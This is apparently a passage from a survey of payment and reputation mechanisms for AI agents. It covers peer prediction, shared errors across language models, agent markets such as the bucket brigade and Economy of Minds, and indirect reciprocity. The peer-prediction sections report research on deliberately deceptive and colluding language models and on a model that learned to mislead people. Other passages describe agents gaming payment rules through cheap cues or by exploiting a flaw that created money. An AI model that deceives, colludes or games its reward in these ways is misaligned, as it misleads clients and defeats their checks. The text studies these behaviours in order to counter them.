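If agents review many similar items, the operator can measure how often they would agree by chance. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh introduced this approach in 2013 for questions with two possible answers. The operator pays an agent 1 if its report on a package matches its peer's report on the same package, and charges it 1 if its report matches the peer's report on a different package.

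In the example, honest agents match with probability 0.680 on the same package and 0.74² + 0.26² = 0.615 on different packages (the similarity to the earlier 0.615 is a coincidence). An honest agent earns the difference, about 0.065 per task. An agent that always says "good" matches an honest peer 74% of the time in both comparisons, so it earns 0 on average. If both agents always say "good", they match every time in both comparisons and again earn 0. An agent that finds a fault expects to gain 0.125 by reporting it and to lose the same amount by hiding it.

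A later version, correlated agreement, extends the rule to questions with more than two answers. It counts two different answers as agreeing if they occur together more often than chance would predict, as four and five stars might. Designers call the rule informed-truthful. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) defines this to mean that truthful reporting is at least as rewarding as any other strategy.

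These rules assume that the tasks are alike and that each agent treats them all the same way. Schoenebeck and Yu describe a reviewer who likes a paper but knows that its topic is generally unpopular. The rule uses patterns of agreement learned across all topics, so it may mispredict the response to this paper, and the reviewer may do better by lying. The rules also need enough tasks. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) proves that a rule of this kind needs at least 2n tasks for questions with n possible answers if it must work without assumptions about how the agents' signals are related. That means at least 4 tasks for good-or-bad verdicts and 20 for ratings from 1 to 10.

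The rule is expensive when inspections take effort. If an inspection costs an agent 1, the client has to pay about 15.4 per match for an average net score of 0.065 to cover that cost. An honest agent would then gain 15.4 on about 22% of tasks and lose 15.4 on 16% of them. These gains and losses average out over thousands of tasks, but an agent with little money or few tasks might reasonably prefer not to take part.

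### Agreeing on a cheap cue

Subtracting chance agreement removes the reward for always giving the same answer, but agents can still gain by coordinating on something other than quality. Suppose half the packages have a long instruction file, unrelated to their quality. Two agents could skip the inspection and say "good" whenever the file is long and "bad" otherwise. They would match every time on the same package and half the time on different packages, for a net score of 0.5, nearly eight times what honest agents earn, with almost no work. If only one of them went back to honest inspection, its net score would fall to 0.

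The theorems assume that each agent sees only the signal the client wants, so they don't rule out an equilibrium in which every agent relies on a low-effort shortcut instead. Lu and colleagues cite work on peer grading that found such an equilibrium, where no alternative would make one grader better off without making another worse off.

People who do online labelling work can easily submit a language model's answers instead of their own. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose that the client first collect a model's answers itself, then apply the chance correction only between tasks on which the model gave the same answer. In the software example, the client would compare packages with long files only with each other. Agents that follow the file length would always match in both comparisons and net 0, while honest agents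 would still net 0.065.

The correction works only if the client has a good sample of the cue. Zhang and colleagues tested this on two sets of subjective labels and five language models. When the client and the cheaters used the same model, human answers were more closely correlated with one another than the cheaters' answers were, after allowing for the client's sample. This difference is enough to catch people who copy some or all of their answers. But some correlation between the models' answers usually remained, so the method may miss someone who does the work and then mixes the model's answer into their own. Zhang and colleagues say that catching such people may take substantial checking against known answers.

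Written reviews contain more possible cues, including style and phrases from the item under review. Lu and colleagues used a language model to estimate how likely one review was, given another review of the same item. Their basic rule pays a reviewer for making a peer's review easier to predict, and a stricter version pays only for improving the prediction beyond what the item's summary allows. On reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, both rules scored human reviews highest on average, followed by GPT-4's and then GPT-3.5's. The stricter version penalised the machine-written reviews more heavily.

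### Testing language models on each other

In Schoenebeck and Yu's mechanism, a source and a target each report an opinion, and an expert predicts the target's report before and after seeing the source's. The source earns the amount by which its report improves the prediction. If everyone always said "good", an expert who expected this would predict "good" with certainty both times, so the source would earn nothing. Schoenebeck and Yu prove that honesty pays more in total than any other equilibrium, except those in which agents consistently relabel their answers, such as by swapping "good" and "bad".

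Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied this mechanism to language models. Several participants answer a question, and each takes a turn as source and as target. For every target and every expert, the source earns

log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer),

where both probabilities come from the expert, a language model that need not be able to answer the question itself. The expert also sees three earlier questions with the participants' answers, so it can learn how each of them tends to respond. In an example about the law of evidence, reading one participant's answer lowered the log-probability of another's from −309.0 to −325.4, so the first participant lost 16.4 points.

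Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share a prior, honesty is an equilibrium and pays each agent at least as much as any other equilibrium. They also prove an approximate version for models with different priors, provided there are many participants and experts drawn from the same population. Neither theorem covers collusion.

For their training experiment, they first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. These answers came from four copies of the model, one of which had instructions to deceive, and the only expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about sixty times smaller. The questions came from a set of 37,079 in 85 subjects, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. The original model's accuracy was 50.8%.

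| Steps of deceptive training | Accuracy afterwards (%) | Accuracy after 6,400 steps of peer-prediction training (%) | Share of the loss recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43.1 | 47.7 | 60 |
| 5,000 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 50 |
| 7,000 | 34.2 | 43.2 | 54 |

Qiu and colleagues say this recovers most of the drop, though half to three-fifths is more precise. That is still striking for such a weak expert. Training on a 7-billion-parameter model's direct grades of the answers recovered less.

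Qiu and colleagues' other main finding is that peer prediction gets better at separating honest from deceptive participants as the participants grow larger relative to the model that assesses them. They prompted copies of models with 2, 8 and 27 billion parameters to be either honest or deceptive, and measured how well different scores separated the two groups. Direct grading did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times larger than the assessing model. Peer prediction still worked well when the participants were over 100 times larger. The trend also appeared with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without being told to deceive.

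The proposed explanation is that a strong expert can largely work out the answer itself, so it learns little from the source. A weak expert has to rely on the source, so an honest answer improves its predictions a lot and a deceptive one does more damage.

The detailed results only partly fit this trend. In a separate test with one honest and one deceptive copy of each model, a 360-million-parameter expert gave the honest copy the higher score on 54% of questions when the copies were its own size and, in line with the trend, on 79% when they had 7 billion parameters. But the highest figure in the test, 81%, came from a 7-billion-parameter expert assessing a much smaller model, and the lowest, 44%, came from a 3-billion-parameter expert assessing a larger one. The results seem to depend on which models are used as well as on their relative size.

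Peer-prediction scores were also a poor guide to whether individual answers were correct. Their correlation with correctness was 0.19 when the expert had half a billion parameters and −0.16 when it had 7 billion. Direct grades from a 7-billion-parameter judge had a correlation of 0.24. A client with access to a capable and trustworthy judge would do better to use that judge's grades. When averaged over whole subjects, the scores tracked accuracy closely in mathematics (a correlation of 0.80) and biology (0.82), but not in the humanities (0.02), and the correlation was negative in general knowledge (−0.56).

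Having many deceptive participants is a further risk. In groups of four, a 7-billion-parameter expert scored deceptive participants higher than honest ones once at least two were deceptive. A 360-million-parameter expert mostly still scored the honest ones higher, though results were mixed when three were deceptive. The deceptive participants were separate copies with the same instruction to lie, and they hadn't coordinated their lies, so deliberate collusion could be harder to resist.

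### When honest agents make the same mistakes

All these rules reward agents for reporting what they believe, and beliefs can be wrong in the same way. The probability that two agents are both wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula to study false claims that two models both accept.

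In the software example, both agents have an error rate of 0.2. They are both wrong on 4% of packages if their errors are independent, and on 10.4% if the errors' correlation ρ is 0.4. With that correlation, they would agree on 80.8% of packages instead of 68%, while their agreement across different packages would stay at 61.5%. Under the multi-task rule, the client would pay them 0.193 per task instead of 0.065, about three times as much, although neither has become more accurate. The chance that a package is bad when both agents say so would fall from 64% to 43%.

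A correlation of 0.4 is realistic for language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average of 0.39 among nine models from seven families that had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A panel of k judges with average correlation ρ is worth k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes, which is 2.2 for this panel. The panel's majority was right 72% of the time, but independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. Better methods of combining the votes closed at most 11% of such gaps. The test used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, often on ambiguous sentences, so some of the models' shared errors may be cases where they read a sentence differently from most people.

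Tests with firmer answers show the same pattern. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on that test, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

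*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Some proposals for paying language models assume that the models' mistakes are unrelated. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) treats its agents' reports as independent given the truth because the agents run and process their inputs separately. Separate runs prevent agents from copying one another, but they don't remove mistakes that the agents learned from similar training data.

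Buying reports from models made by different companies only partly avoids shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company had more closely correlated errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 open models using readings of their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of taking the readings, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' individual error rates mattered more than whether they came from the same family.

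Pairwise correlations also understate how often a whole group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on competition mathematics. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the problems, about twice the rate predicted from their pairwise correlations, although this was only 17 problems. No method of choosing among the models' answers can succeed on such a problem, including choosing the answer with the highest peer-prediction score. Bayesian Truth Serum can't help because it needs a minority that has the right answer.

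A client could treat shared errors as another low-effort cue, and use Zhang and colleagues' correction to pay only for agreement beyond what its own model predicts. It would then no longer pay for mistakes its model also makes, or for correct answers its model already gives. Not paying for those correct answers is reasonable if the client wants new information, but not if it wants its model's answers checked.

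Gorbett and colleagues propose looking for contradictions to find errors that models share. If two models both accept that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger, they share an error, which a checker can see without knowing any arithmetic. Up to 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, and contradictions alone could establish a rate of at least 11%. The check misses models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. To find those errors, they trained a detector on the models' internal activity. It ranked a shared error above a correct agreement 82% of the time on the kinds of claims it had trained on, but only 64% to 66% of the time on new datasets, where guessing would give 50%.

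## Can payments between agents make them work together on a task?

The payments described so far reward agents for separate reports. In many tasks, though, several agents act one after another and the only reward comes at the end. Suppose a client pays 10 for a working software repair. Agent A finds the bug, B writes the repair, and C tests it and hands it over. If C collects the whole 10, A and B have no reason to work. If all three share it equally, each gets 3.33 whether or not it did anything useful. If the repair fails, the client can't tell from the result alone which agent caused the failure. Machine-learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

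### Selling the work to the next agent

In 1985 the computer scientist John Holland proposed a market solution, the bucket brigade. At each step, agents bid for the right to act, and the winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The last agent keeps the final reward. Suppose A wins the first step with a bid of 2, which it pays to the operator because no agent acted before it. B then wins the second step with a bid of 5, and C wins the third with a bid of 8.

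| Agent | Pays | Receives | Profit if the repair works | Profit if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 from B | 3 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 8 from C | 3 | 3 |
| C | 8 | 10 from the client, if the repair works | 2 | −8 |

When the repair works, the profits add up to 8, which is the reward minus A's payment to the operator. No agent has to understand the whole chain. B only has to judge whether somebody will pay more than 5 for its repair.

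When a repair fails, C bears the whole loss, so it breaks even only if at least 80% of the repairs it buys work. If B's repairs are bad and C can tell, C doesn't bid and B loses the 5 it paid to A. If C can't tell, it loses money until it goes broke. If the next tester then bids only 4, B loses 1 on every repair, so bad work does eventually lose B money, but possibly only after C has gone broke.

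The bids in the example rise from one step to the next because an agent that usually sells for less than it paid loses money and disappears.

### The Hayek machine

Holland used the bucket brigade in classifier systems, which are collections of simple if-then rules. These systems never learned to link many rules to solve interesting problems. In *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, Baum and Durdanovic (2000) attribute this failure to unclear ownership. Many rules could be active at once and share the reward, so a rule could profit by being active at the right moment even if its action did harm.

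Eric Baum's Hayek machine, named after the economist, auctions the entire problem to one agent at a time. Only the owner may act on the problem, collect any reward from it and sell it to the next agent. The owner can keep the problem by outbidding everyone else, which costs nothing because it pays itself. Trades between agents neither create nor destroy money, and agents that make unprofitable trades go broke. Baum and Durdanovic argue that if agents make only profitable trades under these rules, a newcomer can earn money only by increasing what the whole system earns from outside.

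The agents were short computer programs that began as random code. Wealthy agents created mutated copies of themselves and took a share of the copies' profits. The main test was a puzzle called Blocks World. The system had to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving blocks among three other stacks, and it earned a reward only when the copy was complete. In the best run, the economy solved almost 90% of puzzles with a 200-block stack. A neural network that learned by a standard method managed 8 blocks on an easier version of the puzzle. Both systems had a hand-written function that counted the correctly placed blocks. Without it, the economy solved puzzles of about 50 blocks.

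The agents specialised without being told to. Some cleared wrong blocks away, about a thousand tried different ways of adding correct ones, and a few declared the puzzle finished. Agents bid roughly in proportion to the number of blocks that would be correct after they acted, so the one that would make the most progress usually won the bidding.

Baum and Durdanovic also ran the system with its payment rules broken. When they chose the winner by a lottery weighted by the bids, the system never solved puzzles of more than six blocks. When they left a way to create money, the agents learned to exploit it and stopped solving hard puzzles. When money drained away too quickly, the population collapsed into essentially random programs. These are good tests of the payment rules because the rest of the system stayed the same. The method still had limits on Rubik's cube, where the economy learned to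 unscramble about half of the cube and then stopped improving.

### An auction with a proof

Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* that nobody had proved that the bidding in these systems leads to the best joint result. When winners pay their own bids, an agent gains by bidding less than the step is worth to it, and the agent before it then gets too little credit. Chang and colleagues therefore used a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. An agent's bid then affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so in a single auction it does best by bidding what the step is worth to it. That is any immediate reward plus what the next agent will pay, slightly discounted for the delay.

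If the seller receives the highest bid but the buyer pays only the second-highest, the payments don't balance. Suppose C bids 100 and the next tester bids 8. B receives 100 but C pays 8, and no one pays the other 92. C pays 8 however much it exaggerates, so B's repair can appear to be worth far more than it is. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. Their remedy is to run at least two copies of every agent. The copies value the step equally, so when they bid honestly, the two highest bids are the same and the buyer pays what the seller receives.

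They prove that honest bidding is then an equilibrium, and that honest bidders choose the same actions as the best possible central controller. In one test, the agents had to move five steps along a corridor to reach a reward. Only societies with copies learned the best route. In another test, the reward moved from a green goal to a blue one, and the society adapted faster than a single learner that chose among the same ready-made skills.

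The proof doesn't guarantee that learning agents will reach the honest equilibrium, because other equilibria exist. If two agents value a step at 1 and 2, the first can settle on bidding 100 and the second on bidding 0, so the worse agent always wins. Copying each agent adds competition, which makes this outcome harder to sustain. But this remedy suits a designer who controls every agent, because an outside owner of both copies would gain by telling one to bid low.

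### Paying for the difference each agent makes

Around 2000, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, then at NASA, developed a different solution to the credit problem, called the difference reward. Each agent receives the value of the joint result minus the value the result would have had without that agent, so it can raise its own reward only by raising the value of the joint result. This is the same marginal payment as in Conitzer's forecasting mechanism, applied to actions instead of forecasts.

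In the repair example, removing any one of the three agents reduces the result from 10 to 0, so each agent's difference reward is 10. The rewards total 30, but the task earned only 10. A designer who uses the rewards only as training signals can ignore the shortfall, but a client paying the agents money would have to add 20. Whoever sets the rewards also has to work out what would have happened without each agent, by rerunning the task or using a reliable model of it.

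The bucket brigade avoids both problems because every payment involves only two agents and the total never exceeds what the client and the bidders put in. But it credits agents accurately only if the bids are accurate. If C had bid 6 instead of 8 for the same repair, B's profit would have fallen from 3 to 1 even though its work was just as good.

### An economy of language models

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, applied the bucket brigade to LLM agents. They published the work in June 2026 and revised it in October without changing the main results. Each agent consists of a prompt that decides when it should act, a prompt that tells it what to do, a fixed bid and a sum of money. During training, the economy runs as follows:

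1. Every agent reads the current state of the task and decides whether it is eligible to act.
2. The eligible agent with the highest bid wins the auction.
3. The winner pays its bid to the previous actor, or to the operator at the first step, and then acts. The steps repeat until the task ends, and the last actor collects the reward.
4. From time to time, every agent pays rent, so agents that never do anything useful gradually run out of money.
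5. The operator removes bankrupt agents.
6. A language model writes new agents, either by varying the prompts of the richest agent or by correcting the prompts of agents that failed.

The first time a new agent is eligible, it bids slightly more than its highest-bidding rival, so it is certain to get a trial. Its bid never changes afterwards. In the repair example, a new tester might enter with a bid of 8.1. If its repairs always worked, it would earn 1.9 each time, and B's profit would rise to 3.1. The old tester would stop winning and slowly lose its money to rent.

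Qi and colleagues prove that the highest surviving bid for a recurring situation ends up close to the value of the best available agent. The proof assumes that the situation recurs indefinitely with stable payoffs and that good new agents keep arriving. Training on 30 to 100 tasks falls far short of these conditions. They also describe the payments as Shapley-like, but the result behind this description gives each agent what it adds in the order the agents actually acted, whereas a Shapley share averages that contribution over every possible order.

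The operator does more than the comparison with a free market suggests. If any agent goes bankrupt during a training task, the operator removes it, resets the other agents' money to what it was before, and runs the task again. So if C went bankrupt because it failed to deliver a working repair, A and B wouldn't keep their profits of 3.

### Results on five kinds of task

Qi and colleagues limited what each agent could do. In mathematics, each agent specialised in planning, calculating or checking, and could write only 64 to 256 tokens (word fragments) at a time. In financial research, each agent had only one of four tools. The main comparison was usually with a single agent that used the same model and had access to everything. Other comparisons included GEA, in which agents improve by sharing experience but have no market, and OpenEvolve, which repeatedly rewrites code and keeps the improvements.

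| Task | Economy, mean | Economy, best or only figure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B (% correct) | 43.9 | 57.0 | Single agent 51.9 |
| Financial research (% correct) | 52.5 | 65.0 | Single agent 45.0; debate among agents 50.0; GEA 50.0 |
| Scientific research (% correct) | 8.5 | 20.0 | GEA 1.8 on average, 5.0 at best |
| Mapping calculations onto an AI chip (energy × delay, lower is better) | – | 39.3 | Single agent 43.1; specialised search method 80.2 |
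| Sending data between cloud regions (cost, lower is better) | 673 | 657 | OpenEvolve 930 |

On the mathematics benchmark MATH, the economy's headline accuracy rose from 15.9% before training to 57.0%, above the single agent's 51.9%, but 57.0% was the best run. The mean was 43.9%, 8 points below the single agent. The single agent's figure is an officially reported score for the model, so the test conditions may have differed. An average gain of 28 points is still impressive for agents that write so little at a time. With another model, Gemma-2-9B, the economy's accuracy rose from 4.2% to 45.1%, against 44.3% for the single agent. That margin is too small to show that the economy is better, especially if 45.1% was also a best run.

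The financial and scientific tests had only 20 questions each. In finance, the economy's mean was 2.5 points, or half a question, above that of GEA and the debating agents. In science, the best result was four correct answers out of 20, against one for GEA. The economy did better than the alternatives on both tests, but replacing a few questions could considerably change the size of its lead.

The economy accounts for about a tenth of the improvement in the chip-design result, less than the comparison with the specialised method suggests. The language model accounts for the rest, since the single agent had already reduced the score from 80.2 to 43.1.

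The economy's clearest lead was in the cloud task, where the agents improved a program that initially cost 1,035 to run. Qi and colleagues report a final cost of 673, which they describe as the average of three attempts in one place and the best result in another. Repeated attempts by a group of agents without market selection got no lower than 999. The economy needed only 30 rounds, against 300 for OpenEvolve, but this doesn't show which method used less computing power, because each recorded round contained between 4 and 22 actions and every agent had to decide whether it was eligible before each action. The team plans to compare economies, larger models and single agents with more thinking time at equal computing budgets, according to *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, an article from Harvard's Kempner Institute (John, 2026).

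### What produced the improvement

Qi and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which mattered. The figures below are for financial research.

| Version | Mean (% correct) | Best (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Full economy | 52.5 | 65.0 |
| No auction | 48.0 | 58.5 |
| No new agents based on successful ones | 33.5 | 60.0 |
| No new agents that correct failures | 26.0 | 40.0 |

Removing the auction lowered the mean by 4.5 points, or about one question. Removing either way of creating new agents lowered it by 19 points or more. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from rewriting prompts after successes and failures. The payments may still matter because they determine which agents are rich enough to copy. No test removes only the payment to the previous actor, so the tests don't isolate the effect of the bucket brigade.

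Changing the amounts of money had smaller effects. In mathematics, the mean fell from 43.9% to 41.8% with ten times the rent, to 39.0% with one-fifth the rewards, and to 40.9% with four times the rewards.

Records of individual runs show how the agents' division of labour changed. Early in the scientific training, a physics problem took ten steps, as one agent did the calculations and another checked them, repeatedly handing the work back and forth. By a later problem on protein purification, the calculating agent's prompt included instructions to compare the number of equations with the number of unknowns and to substitute its answers back into the equations. The checking agents judged that they weren't needed, and the problem was solved in three steps.

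Qi and colleagues also added an agent that could use all four financial tools, to see whether it would take over. Its descendants multiplied briefly, then fell to one, while some of the specialist groups grew to between five and eight agents. The generalist's prompt had accumulated broad advice to be careful, while the specialists' prompts had come to describe particular mistakes more exactly, such as using a figure from the wrong financial year.

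These experiments are a long way from a market between independent agents. In each one, all the agents ran on the same frozen language model and differed only in their prompts, bids and money. The researchers designed and ran the market, and John reports that it had only 10 to 17 agents. Most importantly, no agent had an outside owner, and none could change its bid to increase its income. The money was a score that decided which prompts survived. The results are good evidence that market rules can help designers organise agents they control, but they don't test whether the same rules would restrain an owner who wanted to cheat.

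In the paper's theory, an agent that keeps bidding more than its work is worth eventually goes bankrupt and is removed. But colluding agents can survive by supporting one another, as long as the group as a whole doesn't lose money. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that such a group could become a monopoly.

### Agents that misjudge their own abilities

Agents that set their own bids need some idea of what they can do. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) show why with a simple model in *MarketBench*. Suppose a completed task is worth 10 to a client. A cheap agent can do 60% of tasks at a cost of 1 per attempt, and an expensive one can do 80% at a cost of 4, with independent successes. Always using the cheap agent yields an average net value of 5 per task, always using the expensive one yields 4, and using both at once yields 4.2. If each agent knows beforehand which tasks it can do, a market can give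 each task to the cheapest capable agent and skip the tasks neither can do, which raises the average to 7.32.

Fradkin and Krishnan tested whether language models have this knowledge by asking six of them to estimate their chance of fixing each of 93 real software faults, then comparing the estimates with the models' success. They also used each model's estimate, its expected running costs and a $2 penalty for failure to calculate the lowest payment at which it should expect to break even. This payment was the model's bid in a simulated auction, which it won if the bid was below a limit drawn at random between $0 and $1.

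| Model | Average stated chance of success (%) | Actual success (%) | Auctions won (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9 | 80.6 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5 | 80.6 | 28.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8 | 77.4 | 29.3 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3 | 79.6 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2 | 80.6 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4 | 75.3 | 21.6 |

Gemini and GPT-5.2 were equally successful, but Gemini won almost 16 times as many auctions. Leaving aside the small running costs, a model with success probability p breaks even with a bid of 2(1 − p)/p dollars. Based on each model's average estimate of p, Gemini would bid about $0.15 and GPT-5.2 would bid about $1.16, more than the highest possible limit. Bids based on their true success rate would have been about $0.48 for both. The auction therefore rewarded confidence much more than ability. The models also badly underestimated how much text they would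 process. Gemini's estimate was about 1,800 tokens per task, but it used about 56,000.

These models are no longer the latest, and newer ones may predict their own success more accurately. Giving each model its past record raised the mean estimate of success from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual 79.0%. But the average profit in the auctions hardly changed, at about 8 cents per task, because a model that estimates its overall success rate accurately may still be unable to predict which tasks it will fail.

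An agent with good self-knowledge can still bid badly. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) tested whether small reasoning models could choose the most profitable bid from a menu. The models sometimes worked out the values correctly in writing, then chose a different bid, often the highest on the menu, instead of the one they had ranked first. For five of the six models, arithmetic mistakes explained at most 5% of the lost value. A program recovered most of that value by comparing the written values with the final answer and substituting a calculator's bid when they disagreed.

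Fradkin and Krishnan also let the six models bid for real work on 50 of the software faults. The operator chose the winner using each model's price and stated chance of success, and gave the task to a different model if the first attempt failed. The models fixed 29 faults through this market, while GPT-5.2 working alone under the same restrictions fixed 24. To separate the effect of bidding from the effect of having six models, they replaced the auction with a single call to GPT-5.2-pro, which assigned all the work. With this central router, the models fixed 27 faults, compared with 23 in a new run of the market. When the bidders in the market knew their past records, they fixed 28.

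The same market scored 29 in one run and 23 in another, so the differences between these systems could easily be due to chance. Better tools made a larger difference. GPT-5.2 working alone fixed 37 of the 50 faults when it could run tests and revise its work.

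## When does reputation keep self-interested agents cooperating?

A payment rewards an agent for its help immediately, while a good reputation can reward it later, if other agents hear about the help and become more willing to give to it. Game theorists call this indirect reciprocity. In direct reciprocity, the same two agents meet repeatedly and repay each other's favours. Many pairs of agents in a large network may deal with each other only once, so any repayment has to come from other agents.

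Unlike payments, reputation doesn't require anyone to know b and c well enough to set a price between them. But agents have to find out how others have behaved and agree on what counts as good behaviour.

### What a good name is worth

Suppose agents in a donation game alternate between giving and receiving, always with a new partner, and everyone sees what every giver does. Zhu and colleagues analyse a strict rule for this game: everyone gives until somebody refuses, and after that nobody ever gives again. Each agent values a payoff in the next round at γ times the same payoff now, where γ is its discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. An agent that follows the rule pays c now, receives b in the next round, pays c in the round after that, and so on. In today's terms, this is worth

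−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²).

An agent that refuses gets 0 now and 0 in every later round, so giving is at least as good as refusing if γb ≥ c, or γ ≥ c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the discount factor must be at least 1/3. Following the rule is worth about 8.9 to an agent with a discount factor of 0.9. It is worth −0.42 to an agent with a discount factor of 0.2, so that agent does better by refusing. An agent that may soon leave the network is in a similar position to an impatient one, because it may not be there to benefit from its good reputation.

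Reputation sustains cooperation only if refusing to give now reduces an agent's future income. If nobody else sees the refusal and the two partners never meet again, the agent's future income is the same either way, and giving costs it c. A known last round also removes the incentive to give. Agents will refuse in that round whatever happened before, so they lose nothing later by refusing in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

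Universal refusal remains an equilibrium even when γ is well above c/b. If all the other agents refuse regardless of anyone's record, a good record earns nothing, so refusing is the best reply.

### Image scoring

Nowak and Sigmund (1998) developed the first influential mathematical model of indirect reciprocity. Each agent has an image score, which rises when it gives and falls when it refuses, and discriminating agents give only to those with a high enough score. They showed that cooperation is stable only if the probability of knowing a recipient's score exceeds c/b, where c is what the giver loses and b is what the recipient gains.

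An agent that refuses to give saves the cost c, but it loses the benefit b later only if the next giver has heard about the refusal. If that happens with probability q, the expected loss is qb, which must exceed c for a self-interested agent to cooperate. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines this condition with the one for discounting into γq > c/b, where γ is the discount factor. With b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, givers need to know the recipient's record at least 37% of the time. If c were half of b, they would need to know it at least 56% of the time.

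However, image scoring has a serious flaw, which is that it discourages agents from punishing those who refuse to help. Suppose Bob has refused to help someone, and Alice must now decide whether to give to Bob. The system relies on her refusing, but refusing would damage her own score because image scoring ignores her reasons. If her discount factor is 0.9 and everyone knows her record, she would save 1 now and lose 2.7, after discounting, in the next round. Whenever γb > c, the same condition that makes giving worthwhile in general, Alice and everyone else do better by giving to Bob, so he goes unpunished.

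Mistakes make this worse. If a fault stops Alice from giving, the next agent refuses her, gets a bad score for doing so, and is refused in turn. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* reports that later theorists, including Leimar and Hammerstein, found that image scoring can't keep cooperation stable once such errors occur. Geng and colleagues avoid this problem in their condition for image scoring by assuming that agents always refuse recipients with a bad score and learn only how to treat those with a good one.

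A similar flaw affects one of Zhu and colleagues' proofs. They argue that cooperation can last even if agents can't see each other's actions, provided each recipient truthfully tells everyone what the giver did. In the proof, givers refuse anyone who has been reported for refusing, but the reports don't show whether a refusal was punishment or selfishness. An agent that punished a defector would lose its own good reputation, so it would do better to give to the defector. Excusing such refusals would fix this, but it would require a more detailed norm than the one in the proof.

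### The leading eight

A norm in these models has an action rule, which determines whom to help, and an assessment rule, which determines how an action changes the giver's reputation. In 2004 and 2006, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for norms that keep cooperation stable despite occasional errors. They found eight, now known as the leading eight. All of them consider the recipient's reputation when judging the giver, and some also consider the giver's previous reputation. The table compares image scoring with two of the eight, Simple Standing and Stern Judging.

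| What the giver does | Image scoring | Simple Standing | Stern Judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives to a good recipient | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Gives to a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good |

*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) lists four principles that all eight norms share. Good agents help each other and keep their good reputation by doing so. Anyone who refuses to help a good recipient becomes bad. A good agent may refuse to help a bad one without harming its own reputation. A bad agent can redeem itself by helping a good one.

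These principles don't settle how to rate a good agent that helps a bad one, a bad agent that helps a bad one, or a bad agent that refuses to help a bad one. Each of these three cases can be rated good or bad, which gives eight norms. According to Glynatsi and colleagues, human behaviour seems largely consistent with the four principles, though the evidence is mixed on whether people excuse justified punishment.

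The leading eight can tolerate many errors if everyone sees the same ratings. Glynatsi and colleagues' method lets us calculate how many. In their model, each agent is equally likely to give or receive in any round and doesn't discount the future. Under Simple Standing or Stern Judging, an agent keeps its rating until it next has to give, and on average it receives once before then, so a good rating is worth b. If a fraction μ of ratings are reversed, helping a good recipient raises the chance of a good rating from μ to 1 − μ. An agent therefore gains by helping if (1 − 2μ)b > c. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation is stable as long as fewer than a third of the ratings are wrong.

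### When agents judge for themselves

Ohtsuki and Iwasa's model assumes that everyone agrees on each agent's reputation. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* points out that this amounts to having a central authority observe everyone and assign the ratings. In a distributed network, agents may have to form their own opinions from incomplete and unreliable information, so they can disagree even if they all apply the same norm.

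Suppose Carol mistakenly thinks Bob is bad, while everyone else thinks he is good. Alice gives to Bob. Under Stern Judging, Carol now thinks Alice is bad too, because Alice helped someone Carol thinks is bad. If Carol later refuses to help Alice, everyone else will think Carol is bad for refusing a good agent, so one mistake will have led to disagreements about all three agents.

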